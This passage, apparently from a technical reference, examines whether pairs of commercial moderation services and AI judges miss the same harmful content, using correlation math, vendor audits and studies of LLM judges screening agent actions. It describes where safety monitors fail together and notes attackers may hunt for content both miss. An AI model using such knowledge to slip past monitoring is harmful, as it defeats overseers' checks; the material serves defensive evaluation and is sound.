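# Can a deployer show that two commercial content-safety services fail independently?

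## What does it mean for two moderation services to fail independently?

A hosted moderation service is a content classifier that runs on a vendor's servers. A customer sends it text, and often images, through an API (an interface that lets one program call another) and gets back flags or scores for categories such as hate, violence and self-harm, but never receives the classifier itself. Deployers, the companies that put AI products into use, often call such a service twice in each exchange, first on the user's prompt and then on the model's answer before the user sees it. Game studios, marketplaces and social platforms use the same services to check chat, listings and posts.

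Most of the big AI and cloud companies offer a moderation service. OpenAI's is free. It takes text and images and returns an overall flag, plus a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. Microsoft sells Azure AI Content Safety, which rates text and images for four harms (sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm) at several levels of severity. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has Bedrock Guardrails. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) describes an interface that lets a deployer screen any text with Guardrails without running a model on Amazon's cloud. Google has two products. Model Armor screens prompts and responses for applications on any cloud, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*. The other, covered in Google Cloud's *Moderate text*, is a text classifier that scores 16 categories, several of which are sensitive topics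 such as religion and finance rather than harms. The French company Mistral offers a service with 11 categories, including jailbreaking and personal data. Its current model is mistral-moderation-2603, according to Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing*.

Google's Jigsaw unit is shutting down Perspective API, which scores the toxicity of online comments. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as the service's last day. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests after February and offers no direct help with migration. As of early December the service still runs, but it is too close to shutdown to be worth using in a new pair, and a deployer who already has it in a pair needs a replacement within weeks. The deployer's knowledge of the old pair's joint behaviour will not carry over to the new one.

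### From scores to misses

A score blocks nothing until someone sets a threshold, and sometimes the vendor sets it. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) points out that the threshold behind OpenAI's flags is internal to the API and invisible from outside. A deployer can, however, ignore the flags and apply its own threshold to the scores. Mistral chooses its default threshold by performance on an internal test set and lets customers change it. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* advises customers to experiment with the severity levels and set them for their own use.

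Settings with the same name are not equivalent across vendors, so a deployer who sets both AWS's and Google's filters to "High" gets one very strict service and one very permissive one. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes "High" as the strictest filter strength, which blocks everything that the classifier rates as harmful with low confidence or higher. In Google's Model Armor, "High" is the most lenient choice, because it flags only content that is very likely to be a violation.

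A miss is harmful content that a service lets through. Whether something is a miss depends on the classifier, the threshold, and what the deployer counts as harmful. For example, advice on how to shoplift clearly falls under OpenAI's "illicit" category but has no obvious place among Microsoft's four harms. If the deployer's policy forbids such advice and a service passes it, that is a miss, regardless of what the vendor intended the product to cover. The opposite error is a false alarm, which is harmless content that a service flags.

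The deployer can see all of the above, but it usually cannot see how the vendor made the classifier, including four ingredients that matter here. Vendors usually build a moderation service on a guard model, which is trained to classify whether a prompt or response breaks a safety policy. The guard model often starts as a general-purpose language model, called the *base model*. If the base model handles Swahili poorly, the guard model probably will too. The *training data* are the examples of harmful and harmless text from which the classifier learned. The *labels* are the verdicts on those examples, and they reflect the habits of whoever gave them, including any instructions about borderline cases. Often a larger model, the *teacher model*, supplies the labels instead of people, and the classifier can learn the teacher model's mistakes.

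Two vendors may share a base model, teacher, dataset or source of labels without knowing it, or without telling anyone. This reference calls that *shared lineage*. Vendors publish little about it, though Mistral, for instance, has described its classifier as based on Ministral 8B 24.10, one of its own small language models. In the extreme case, two brands sell the same engine. According to UiPath's release notes, *May 2026* (2026), the harmful-content guardrail in its automation software runs on Azure AI Content Safety. A deployer who added Azure's service as a second check on UiPath's guardrail would be paying to run the same engine twice, perhaps at a different threshold.

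### The multiplication argument

A deployer with two moderation services usually blocks an item if either service flags it, so harmful content gets through only if both miss it. If each service misses one harmful item in ten, and the misses are independent, both will miss one in a hundred. This multiplication argument makes a second service look worthwhile, because it is very hard to cut a single classifier's misses tenfold.

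Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, finds the same argument behind stacking checks on the actions of AI agents. In that paper, two AI judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions. If they had failed independently, both would have missed about 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, trace the premise to operational advice that recommends stacking defences because their mistakes are likely to be uncorrelated. People tend to infer this from how different the defences look and rarely measure it.

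In this reference, two services *fail independently* when their joint miss rate, the share of harmful items that both miss, equals the product of their separate miss rates. Equivalently, learning that service A missed an item does not change the probability that service B missed it. Multiplying the separate rates to get the joint rate is valid only under this condition. This meaning is narrower than the everyday one, because services from rival companies whose engineers have never met can still fail together far more often than the product predicts. In *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of research on redundant software, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) complain about the "profligate way" in which writers on the subject use the word "independence", and note that only the statistical sense has a formal definition.

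### Measuring the departure

Take a set of harmful items and send every one to both services. For each service, write 1 next to an item it missed and 0 next to an item it caught. The failure correlation, φ, is the ordinary correlation between the two columns. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the separate miss rates, it fixes the joint rate exactly:

$$\text{joint miss rate} = p_1 p_2 + \varphi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

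This formula is an identity, so it requires no modelling assumptions. The covariance of two columns of zeros and ones is the joint rate minus $p_1 p_2$, each column has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for its own rate $p$, and the correlation φ is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Rearranging gives the formula. The first term is the joint failure rate obtained by multiplying the two services' rates, and the second is the error in that estimate. When φ = 0, the error is zero and the failures are independent.

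Suppose a deployer sends the same 1,000 harmful items to services A and B, and each misses 100. If the services failed independently, we would expect about 10 items to be missed by both, but the deployer counts 46. Later sections reuse this example.

| | B misses | B catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A misses** | 46 | 54 | 100 |
| **A catches** | 54 | 846 | 900 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

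The joint rate is 0.046, which exceeds the product by 0.036. Dividing that difference by $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.09$ gives φ = 0.4.

Multiplying the two services' miss rates understates the leak by a factor of 4.6, because B misses 46% of the items A has already missed, not the 10% that its overall record would suggest. But B still catches 54 of A's 100 misses, so the pair leaks less than half of what A leaks alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed state that positive correlation shrinks the gain from a second layer, and that the gain disappears only when the second layer blocks nothing that the first admits. A failed independence claim therefore doesn't justify cancelling the second contract, though it does rule out writing "1%" in the safety documentation.

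When either service's flag is enough to block an item, the pair misses harmful content only if both services miss it, but blocks harmless content if either one wrongly flags it. If each service wrongly flags 2% of harmless content, the pair wrongly flags between 2% (if they flag the same items) and 4% (if they never flag the same items). Correlation between false alarms therefore helps, because the pair blocks fewer harmless posts and annoys fewer users.

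φ = 0.4 sounds substantial, so a deployer might relax on hearing 0.1. Whether it should depends on the miss rates. When each service misses 10%, a φ of 0.1 gives a joint rate of 1.9%, about double the prediction. When each misses 1%, the same φ gives roughly 0.11% against a predicted 0.01%, which is eleven times as much. The product shrinks with the square of the miss rate and the error term only in proportion to it, so the better the two services are, the more damage a small correlation does to the multiplication argument.

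### What holds without any assumption

The two separate miss rates only set bounds on the joint miss rate. Any item that both services missed counts towards each service's own misses, so the joint rate cannot exceed the smaller of $p_1$ and $p_2$. It can be zero whenever the two rates sum to no more than 1. In the example, two solo rates of 10% are compatible with anything from 0 to 100 joint misses. More precise solo testing would give better estimates of the two totals of 100 but would not narrow this range.

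The upper limit on misses is still useful. If a deployer blocks whatever either service flags, the pair misses no more than the better service would alone on the same inputs and at the same thresholds. The deployer can claim this without knowing how either vendor's service works, but this guarantee isn't why they bought the second service.

Yang offers a way to express a joint rate that some readers will find easier than a correlation: ask how many independent layers would have produced it. With $g$ for the geometric mean of the separate miss rates (the square root of $p_1 p_2$ for a pair), the *effective number of layers* is

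$$n = \frac{\ln(\text{joint miss rate})}{\ln g}$$

Two services that fail independently have a value of 2 on this measure. The value in the example is ln(0.046)/ln(0.1), or about 1.3. The deployer pays for two layers but gets the equivalent of about 1.3 independent layers, each with a 10% miss rate.

Both φ and the layer count mislead when the two services differ in quality, as real pairs usually will. Suppose A misses 5% and B misses 20%, including everything A misses. B then adds nothing to A, yet φ is about 0.46 and the layer count is 1.3, rather than 1 for both. φ can reach 1 only when the two miss rates are equal. Yang gives its maximum for $p_1 \le p_2$ as $\sqrt{p_1(1-p_2)/(p_2(1-p_1))}$, and the layer count has a corresponding minimum of $\ln p_1/\ln g$. These figures are almost the same as those for the pair above in which B catches more than half of A's misses, so neither number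 means much without the two separate miss rates.

The identity also holds only under certain conditions. Both services have to see the same input. If one screens prompts and the other screens answers, their misses concern different texts. The same problem arises if Bedrock Guardrails masks parts of a text instead of blocking it and the second service receives the masked version. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish whether two defences fail on the same prompt from whether an attacker who may rewrite the prompt for each defence can get the same harmful request past both. The identity covers only the first question, and only for the mix of content in the test, because φ changes with the mix. OpenAI and Mistral also both intend to keep upgrading the models behind their endpoints, and both warn that custom thresholds may need recalibration, so a φ measured in the spring may no longer describe the same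 two services by the autumn.

### Why unrelated services still fail together

The deployer in the example cannot conclude from the 46 joint misses that the vendors have something in common, such as a base model or training set.

In the 1980s, aerospace engineers hoped to make flight-control programs safer by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the computer take a majority vote. They hoped, or sometimes assumed, that the versions would fail independently, as separate pieces of hardware more or less do. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a report from NASA's Langley Research Center, showed why engineers should not expect this even when the teams never communicate.

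Their model starts from the observation that some inputs are harder than others. For any input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all the programs that teams might have written which would fail on $x$. Now draw two programs at random, with no influence of one on the other. The chance that both fail on $x$ is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over inputs, the joint failure rate is the mean of $\theta^2$, whereas the multiplication argument uses the square of the mean of $\theta$. The difference between those two quantities is the variance of $\theta$:

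$$\text{joint failure rate} = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The variance in difficulty is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that can occur is equally hard. So independent failure requires constant difficulty, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unreasonable to expect in most applications. In their example, two similar coins each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and a random choice between the conditions applies to both coins at once. Each coin lands tails half the time overall. Both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent, although neither coin affects the other.

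With moderation the effect can be far larger, because difficulty varies much more. Suppose 90% of harmful items are easy and each of two services misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each service misses 82%. Each service then misses 10% overall. Suppose also that the services fail independently within each group. Out of 1,000 harmful items, both services miss fewer than one of the 900 easy ones and about 67 of the 100 hard ones. The joint miss rate is 6.8%, nearly seven times the 1% expected if the services failed independently overall, and φ is 0.64. All of this correlation comes from combining the two groups in one test set.

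A milder split reproduces the deployer's result. If services miss 3.7% of the plain items and 67% of the hard ones, each still misses 10% overall, and the expected number of joint misses is 46. So two vendors with nothing in common can produce the same table as two vendors with the same teacher model. Yang similarly concludes from the AI judges that difficulty alone can make separately built components fail together, so the correlation that remains after a rough adjustment for difficulty is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

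Fresh slang and heavy irony could plausibly make an item hard for every service, and the vendors' documentation suggests other causes. Model Armor does not decode text in Base64 or similar encodings. Microsoft names eight languages on which it specifically trained and tested most of its Content Safety models, and warns that quality may vary in others. A second vendor that had made the same ordinary engineering choices would have the same gaps, even without copying the first.

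Eckhardt and Lee also tried to estimate how much variation in difficulty across inputs it takes to do harm, using invented but moderate numbers. In one case, on almost 99% of inputs none of the possible programs fails, and even on the worst inputs only one program in ten fails. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would push the failure probability below one in a billion. With the uneven difficulty taken into account, reaching that level takes seventeen versions. The independence assumption was wrong despite the tiny average failure rate, because the error depends on how unevenly failures are spread across inputs.

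The theorem concerns the average over many random draws of two programs, but a deployer has one particular pair. Eckhardt and Lee note that two given versions may happen to fail on entirely separate inputs, and that this would no more refute the theorem than two heads in two tosses would prove a coin biased. So the theorem does not establish that A and B fail together. It does mean that, before any joint measurement, it is reasonable to expect two services built in broadly the same way to have a joint miss rate above the product of their individual miss rates. A claim of independence therefore needs evidence of its own.

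### When a pair can do better than independence

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both programs come out of the same pool, so that what is hard for one is equally hard for the other on average. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If two teams work by different methods, each method has its own difficulty function, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, and the variance gives way to a covariance:

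$$\text{joint failure rate} = p_A p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance between two services' miss rates can be negative. Suppose half of the harmful items are short posts in coded slang and half are long, polite documents. Service A misses 2% of the slang and 18% of the documents, and service B does the reverse, so each misses 10% overall. If the services fail independently within each half, the joint miss rate there is 0.02 × 0.18, or 0.36%. The pair therefore misses about 4 items in 1,000, where independence overall would predict 10. Littlewood and Miller found this kind of better-than-independent failure theoretically possible, and Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* reaches the same conclusion for redundant hardware. Because a second service can do better than independence predicts, a deployer should want few joint misses rather than independence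 itself.

The favourable result probably offers little comfort to someone who rents two commercial services, because it depends on the services having weaknesses that complement each other. In software engineering, a project manager can try to arrange that by making teams use different languages, tools or methods, which researchers call forced diversity. No one can force it on two moderation vendors. They choose their own methods, compete for the same customers, and have good reason to adopt whatever technique works best at the moment. That looks more like Eckhardt and Lee's single pool than like two deliberately opposed methods, though nobody outside the vendors can be sure.

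Littlewood and colleagues distinguish three kinds of diversity: in the process (who built the product, and how), in the product (what differs inside it) and in failure behaviour (which inputs it fails on). The hope is that each kind leads to the next, but the connections are weak. Different vendors, base models and datasets are diversity of the first two kinds, but the joint miss rate depends only on the third.

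The line between lineage and difficulty is also blurry, because how hard an item is depends on how classifiers are built. If every vendor starts from a language model that learned mostly from English web text, harmful text in Amharic is hard for all of them, which could be described as shared difficulty or as a very diffuse kind of shared lineage. The choice of description doesn't change the joint miss rate, but it does affect what a deployer can conclude from investigating the services' origins. Evidence of a common base model or teacher is a reason to expect more joint misses, but evidence that there is none rules out only that cause, and some content would still be hard for both services. Even a deployer who could prove that its two vendors had no model, dataset, teacher or labelling firm in common would not know whether the pair misses 10 items in a thousand or 68.

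## How often do services and models from different vendors miss the same content?

No one seems to have published a count of joint misses for any pair of commercial moderation services. Several teams have done most of the work needed for one by sending the same harmful text to several services, but their main results report each service's miss rate separately. The best measurements of φ come from general-purpose chat models. φ averages about 0.4 between models from different vendors, roughly the value in the example of services A and B.

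### Audits of commercial services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five services with over five million queries between March and August 2024: Amazon Comprehend, Google's text classifier, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Perspective API and Azure Content Moderator, which is a different Microsoft product from Azure AI Content Safety. The test texts came from four hate speech datasets. Civil Comments (longer comments) and HateXplain (short posts) contain mostly explicit hate. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and the largely machine-written ToxiGen concentrate on implicit hate, which demeans a group through stereotype, irony or insinuation rather than slurs.

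Each cell gives the miss rate, then the false-alarm rate.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.1% / 7.5% | 20% / 44.2% | 25.1% / 12.9% | 51.9% / 7.2% |
| Google | 1.8% / 58.4% | 4% / 76.8% | 22.4% / 50.3% | 35.5% / 39.1% |
| Microsoft | 28.1% / 20.4% | 10.3% / 61.2% | 42% / 32% | 63.9% / 16.4% |
| OpenAI | 25.6% / 17.1% | 8.9% / 41.1% | 53.4% / 9% | 33.2% / 5.6% |
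| Perspective | 20.9% / 3.3% | 20.6% / 42.3% | 55% / 21.8% | 75.4% / 1.2% |

OpenAI's 33.2% miss rate on ToxiGen looks wrong. Hartmann and colleagues also report its accuracy as 70.3%. Because half the dataset is hateful, that accuracy and a 5.6% false-alarm rate imply a miss rate of about 54%.

Every service missed a larger share of the hate in both implicit datasets than in either explicit one. Google missed the least overall, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless texts in three of the four datasets, a result few deployers would want. Some of the misses depend on where the threshold is set. Perspective missed three quarters of the hate in ToxiGen, but a lower threshold would have caught much more, since a randomly chosen hateful text had an 83% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

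The team also read a sample of 1,086 misses and recorded why each service seemed to fail. For every service, implicit hate made up 19% to 28% of the recorded reasons, descriptive statements 15% to 22%, and unusual names for the targeted group 8% to 15%. The five services therefore have similar weaknesses, at least as of 2024.

Results on real incidents are worse. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected 68 documented conversations in which a deployed chatbot misbehaved and replayed them through ten moderation systems. OpenAI's service flagged 8 of the 68, Perspective 7, Mistral's 29, and Azure AI Content Safety (with Microsoft's separate detector for prompt attacks) 33. On 68 corrected versions of these conversations, OpenAI and Perspective raised no false alarms, Azure raised one, and Mistral raised 19.

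More than a third of the incidents that Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed involved misinformation, which these services do not try to detect. When the team gave GPT-4o the whole conversation and a list of the hazards, it flagged 61 of the 68 incidents. Many of the misses therefore had more to do with what the products cover and how much of the conversation they receive than with the difficulty of the text. The team warns against treating so small a collection as a quantitative benchmark.

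*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) reports the widest disagreement between services. The study built 958,500 hateful sentences from templates, each combining one of 125 groups with one of 55 hateful phrases and, usually, a call to act. It added harmless sentences and scored everything with seven systems: the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and Mistral, Perspective API, and four general chat models with a prompt. Mistral's endpoint gave the hateful sentences an average score of 0.943 with little variation, while OpenAI's scores varied far more. For hateful sentences about "woke people", the averages were 0.943 from Mistral and 0.417 from OpenAI. Positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan scored above 0.99 with Mistral and about 0.03 with OpenAI.

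Fasching and Lelkes report scores and thresholds, but their main text does not give the number of sentences that two systems both passed. That number would be less useful to a deployer than the large set of sentences suggests, because they are all variations on 55 phrases.

Newer work still doesn't show how often different services or models miss the same content. *SITO* (2026), an audit of one commercial text-safety API in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian), describes independent evidence on such services' errors as scarce. *Safety-Flag* (2026) covers guard models that anyone can download. Meta's Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items in that study and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, but these are also separate rates, which don't show how many items both models missed.

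Getting joint rates from these studies would probably take little extra work. Hartmann and colleagues ran the same datasets through all five services. If they kept each service's result for each item, they could count in an afternoon how often both services in each of the ten pairs missed the same item.

### What the audits can and cannot show about joint misses

When two services each miss more than half of the harmful items, they must miss some of the same ones. On ToxiGen, Perspective missed 75.4% and Microsoft missed 63.9%, so the share missed by both was between 39.3% and 63.9%. If the services failed independently, that share would be 48.2%, which is within the range. The separate miss rates are consistent with any φ from −0.43 to 0.76.

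The same arithmetic on the RealHarm incidents shows that a pair of services can be useless without being correlated. OpenAI missed 60 of the 68 conversations and Perspective missed 61, so both missed at least 53, or about 78%. Multiplying the two miss rates predicts about 54 joint misses, so a rate this high would be expected even if the services failed independently. The deployer's problem would be weak services, and replacing one with a less correlated service of the same quality could hardly help.

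Disagreement between services is also poor evidence of independence. The share of harmful items on which two services disagree is $p_1 + p_2$ minus twice the joint miss rate. Suppose two services disagree on 15% of harmful items. If each misses 8%, both miss the same 0.5%, slightly less than the 0.64% expected under independence. If instead one misses 5% and the other 20%, both miss the same 5%, as in the earlier example of a second service that adds nothing. A large part of the gap that Fasching and Lelkes found between Mistral and OpenAI could come from a difference in strictness, because a strict service and a lenient one will often disagree even if they rank every sentence in the same order.

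Similar weak spots don't give a value for φ either. Two services might each miss half of all implicit hate, and those could be the same half or opposite halves. But shared weak spots make a positive φ likely, for the reason Eckhardt and Lee gave. The published rates allow a rough calculation for a test set whose harmful items come half from Civil Comments and half from ToxiGen, if we assume that Amazon and Perspective fail independently within each half.

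| | Amazon misses | Perspective misses | Both miss, if independent within the half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments half | 8.1% | 20.9% | 1.7% |
| ToxiGen half | 51.9% | 75.4% | 39.1% |
| Whole set | 30.0% | 48.2% | 20.4% |

Multiplying the rates for the whole set would predict 14.4%, so mixing the two datasets alone produces a φ of about 0.26. The true φ could be higher or lower, because nobody has published whether the two services fail independently within either dataset.

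### Do general-purpose models make the same mistakes?

Hosted moderation services usually start from a language model, so it matters whether language models from different companies err on the same inputs. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to about 14,000 questions on another. For every pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. The average was 42% for the 349 models, where random choice among the wrong answers would give about 13%, and 60% for the 71 models, where it would give 33%.

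Two models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers 2 to 7 percentage points more often, after adjusting for other features. A common architecture added almost 8 points on the one leaderboard where that information was available. Pairs of accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. On the smaller leaderboard, accuracy mattered more than the developer did. One unusual pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

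These percentages cannot be converted into joint miss rates. A deployer needs to know how often both services are wrong at once, but Kim and colleagues' main measure covers only cases where both are already wrong. Two moderation services that miss the same harmful item always agree, because the only way to miss it is to call it harmless. The predictors are more useful, since they suggest that choosing a second vendor does little to ensure different mistakes, and that better models may give less variety.

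Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared each rating with a human's. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65. This measure is closer to φ, but the figure is probably too high, because both models appeared to err in the same direction whenever the human rating was unusual.

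A measure that also works for yes-or-no decisions comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They start from the problem that accurate models agree with each other simply because both are usually right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy will both be right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. An existing measure, error consistency, removes this chance agreement:

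$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share that two independent models with the same accuracies would produce. The measure k is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always fail together. In the example, services A and B both miss 46 items and both catch 846, so $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.892. Since $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.82, k is 0.4. This equals φ because A and B have the same miss rate; with unequal rates the two measures differ somewhat.

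Goel and colleagues' own version, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities a model assigns to each answer, not only its final choice. For plain flags, CAPA reduces to the formula above. A deployer could try to use the services' scores in CAPA, but vendors do not put scores on a common scale. Fasching and Lelkes inferred that Mistral's endpoint flags text scoring above about 0.63 and OpenAI's flags text scoring above about 0.40.

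By this measure, models' mistakes grew more similar as the models became more capable, which fits what Kim and colleagues found about accuracy. This matters for moderation because vendors are likely to move their services to stronger base models. Two such services might still let less through in total, because each would miss less. But the multiplication argument would become less reliable, both because φ would rise and because, as shown earlier, the same φ makes the result less accurate when miss rates are low.

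Both studies used exam-style questions and models from early 2025 or earlier. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested models as judges, which is closer to moderation, and reported φ directly. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with their majority.

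Each judge was wrong on between 28% and 36% of the pairs. φ between judges averaged 0.391 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, though even one such item would be unlikely if their errors were independent. Two judges from the same company had a φ of about 0.44, only slightly above the cross-company average of 0.389. The three most correlated pairs of judges were all from different companies, and the highest φ was 0.60, between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a second task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers, φ averaged 0.44 and having the same developer made more difference.

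The "two votes" in the title come from a standard formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\varphi}$$

With nine judges and an average φ of 0.391, the effective number of votes is 2.18. This figure applies to panels that decide by majority, whereas the effective number of layers describes a pair that blocks whatever either member flags. A deployer should therefore use Kohli's φ but not the vote count.

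There are also two reasons to be cautious about the φ. Some of the judges' "errors" are on sentences where the hundred people disagreed, and a judge that is wrong a third of the time is very different from a service that misses 5% of harmful posts. Kohli checked whether ambiguity explained the result. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes.

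### Judges and rules for agent actions

The October 2026 study by Yang, the source of the earlier example of two AI judges with equal miss rates, is the closest thing to a test of how often safety filters miss the same content. The full study provides evidence about using different vendors, but that example alone does not, because both judges are Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 (an older Opus answered some of the queries).

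Yang assembled 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as shell commands and database operations. Of these, 560 are labeled as ones that should be blocked. Five layers judged every action. Four were chat models, the two above plus Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The fifth was a rule layer that uses no language model and blocks or flags any action whose text matches one of 174 patterns. A layer could also ask for human review, which the table counts as a miss because nothing has stopped the action yet.

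| Pair | Both missed, of 560 | Expected if independent | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus and Sonnet | 53 | 11.7 | 0.60 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 52 | 14.5 | 0.50 |
| Haiku and Opus | 35 | 8.3 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 31 | 7.5 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 27 | 6.0 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 32 | 10.5 | 0.33 |
| Rules and Haiku | 14 | 10.6 | 0.05 |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 10 | 7.7 | 0.04 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 14 | 14.9 | −0.01 |
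| Rules and Opus | 7 | 8.5 | −0.02 |

Every pair of judges missed at least three times as many actions together as expected if their misses were independent. The pairs that include GPT-5.5 did a little better than the all-Anthropic pairs, but Yang had collected GPT-5.5's verdicts under different and poorly recorded conditions. To get a cleaner comparison, Yang added a judge from DeepSeek and ran it on two of the three sets of actions. Its correlation (φ) with the other four judges was between 0.40 and 0.50, so Yang reports no advantage from mixing vendors where the records are good. Mixing vendors could still give a small advantage, but independence between vendors does not look possible on these data.

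The miss counts depend heavily on whether a request for review counts as a catch. GPT-5.5 requested review for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Counting those requests as catches reduces its misses from 55 to 8, and the misses it shares with Haiku from 31 to 6. The same issue arises when a deployer sends content with middling moderation scores to human moderators. Whether that content counts as caught depends on whether a moderator reads it in time.

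The rule layer, by contrast, showed no detectable correlation with any of the four judges, although Yang's formal test could not establish independence either. Yang took each possible trio of judges, listed the dangerous actions that all three missed, and checked how many a further layer would catch. Across the four trios, the rule layer caught 86 of these missed actions and the remaining judge caught 22.

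Accuracy on its own was a bad guide to which layer to add. An extra pack of rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught none of the actions that any trio of judges had let through. A deployer can therefore learn little from a vendor's headline accuracy about what its service would add. The useful number is the share of the first service's misses that the second one catches.

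The rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in the two sets that Yang's project had used to tune or patch them, but 52.9% (46 of 87) in a third set, which covered cloud systems and other areas that the rules did not target. A layer that misses half of all dangerous actions lets through about half of its partner's misses even if the two fail independently. Each layer that Yang ran also missed more than half of a collection of risky shell scripts from another research team. On those scripts, the overlap between the rules' misses and the judges' misses was about midway between the level expected under independence and complete overlap. So the near-zero correlation is partly due to the particular test set.

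Some of the judges' correlation may arise because some actions are hard to judge. Yang estimated an action's difficulty from how many of the other layers failed on it, and attributed between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses to difficulty, depending on which layers were used for the estimate and what counted as a miss. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which explained only about 7% of the judges' shortfall on the main task. The figures probably differ because the cases people disagree on aren't the ones models get wrong. Neither study can show how much of the remainder comes from shared training.

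### How much of this applies to hosted services?

Of these results, the positive correlation between errors is the safest to extend to two hosted services. General models from different vendors showed it on every task tested, and the theory of varying difficulty predicts it. The audits also found that commercial services do poorly on the same kind of content.

The size of φ is much less certain. Yang lists judges other than general-purpose chat models as untested, and most hosted moderation services are in that group. The closest earlier measurement Yang found covered seven jailbreak defences, one of them a safety classifier, and φ was between 0.30 and 0.75 for all fifteen pairs that could be measured. But all seven defences protected the same model against an attacker that was adapting to them, so φ may be lower on ordinary traffic.

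Hosted services could be either more or less alike than chat models. Any shared lineage would raise φ, and so would the overlap between vendors' lists of harms. But moderation services are often small models, and Kim and colleagues found that less accurate models share fewer mistakes. Vendors also draw the line between acceptable and harmful content in different places. If a deployer's policy is broader than either product, each product may cover some of what the other leaves out, or both may leave out the same thing, as with misinformation in the RealHarm incidents.

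The result about rules is worth trying to apply to content moderation, though the benefit is likely to be modest. A deployer can write a list of known slurs, scam links or coded terms without any vendor's help, and such a list fails for different reasons than a language model does. But it won't catch implicit hate, where Hartmann and colleagues found the commercial services weakest.

A deployer who needs a rough figure before running any test could assume a φ between 0.3 and 0.6. If two services each miss 10% of harmful items, that range means both would miss 37 to 64 of every 1,000 harmful items, compared with 10 if they failed independently. This estimate is good enough for deciding whether a second contract is worth a trial. However, the range is a guess based on other models doing other tasks, all tested on fixed sets of examples. A determined attacker who looks for content that both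 services miss could succeed much more often than these averages suggest.

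## How should a deployer test for joint misses, and how many examples does it take?

To test for joint misses, a deployer sends the same labelled items to both services and counts the harmful ones that both let through. A few hundred harmful items are usually enough to show that two services fail together, but showing that they don't takes far more. Ruling out a joint miss rate twice what independence predicts takes about 1,000 harmful items if each service misses 10% of them, and about 25,000 if each misses 2%. Better services therefore need larger tests, and in a large test a few wrong labels can distort the result more than chance does.

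### Running the test

Deployers have little official guidance. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that consistent practices for AI evaluations are "only beginning to emerge". A sound joint-miss test has seven steps.

1. Draw items at random from the deployer's own traffic, before either service has blocked anything. φ changes with the mix of content, so another company's mix gives another company's φ. A sample of flagged items won't do. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), an audit of a social network's moderation, used flagged posts to check how many flags were right, but needed a random sample of the whole stream to estimate how much harm the system missed. Near-duplicates should go, because 40 copies of one scam message carry about as much information as one.

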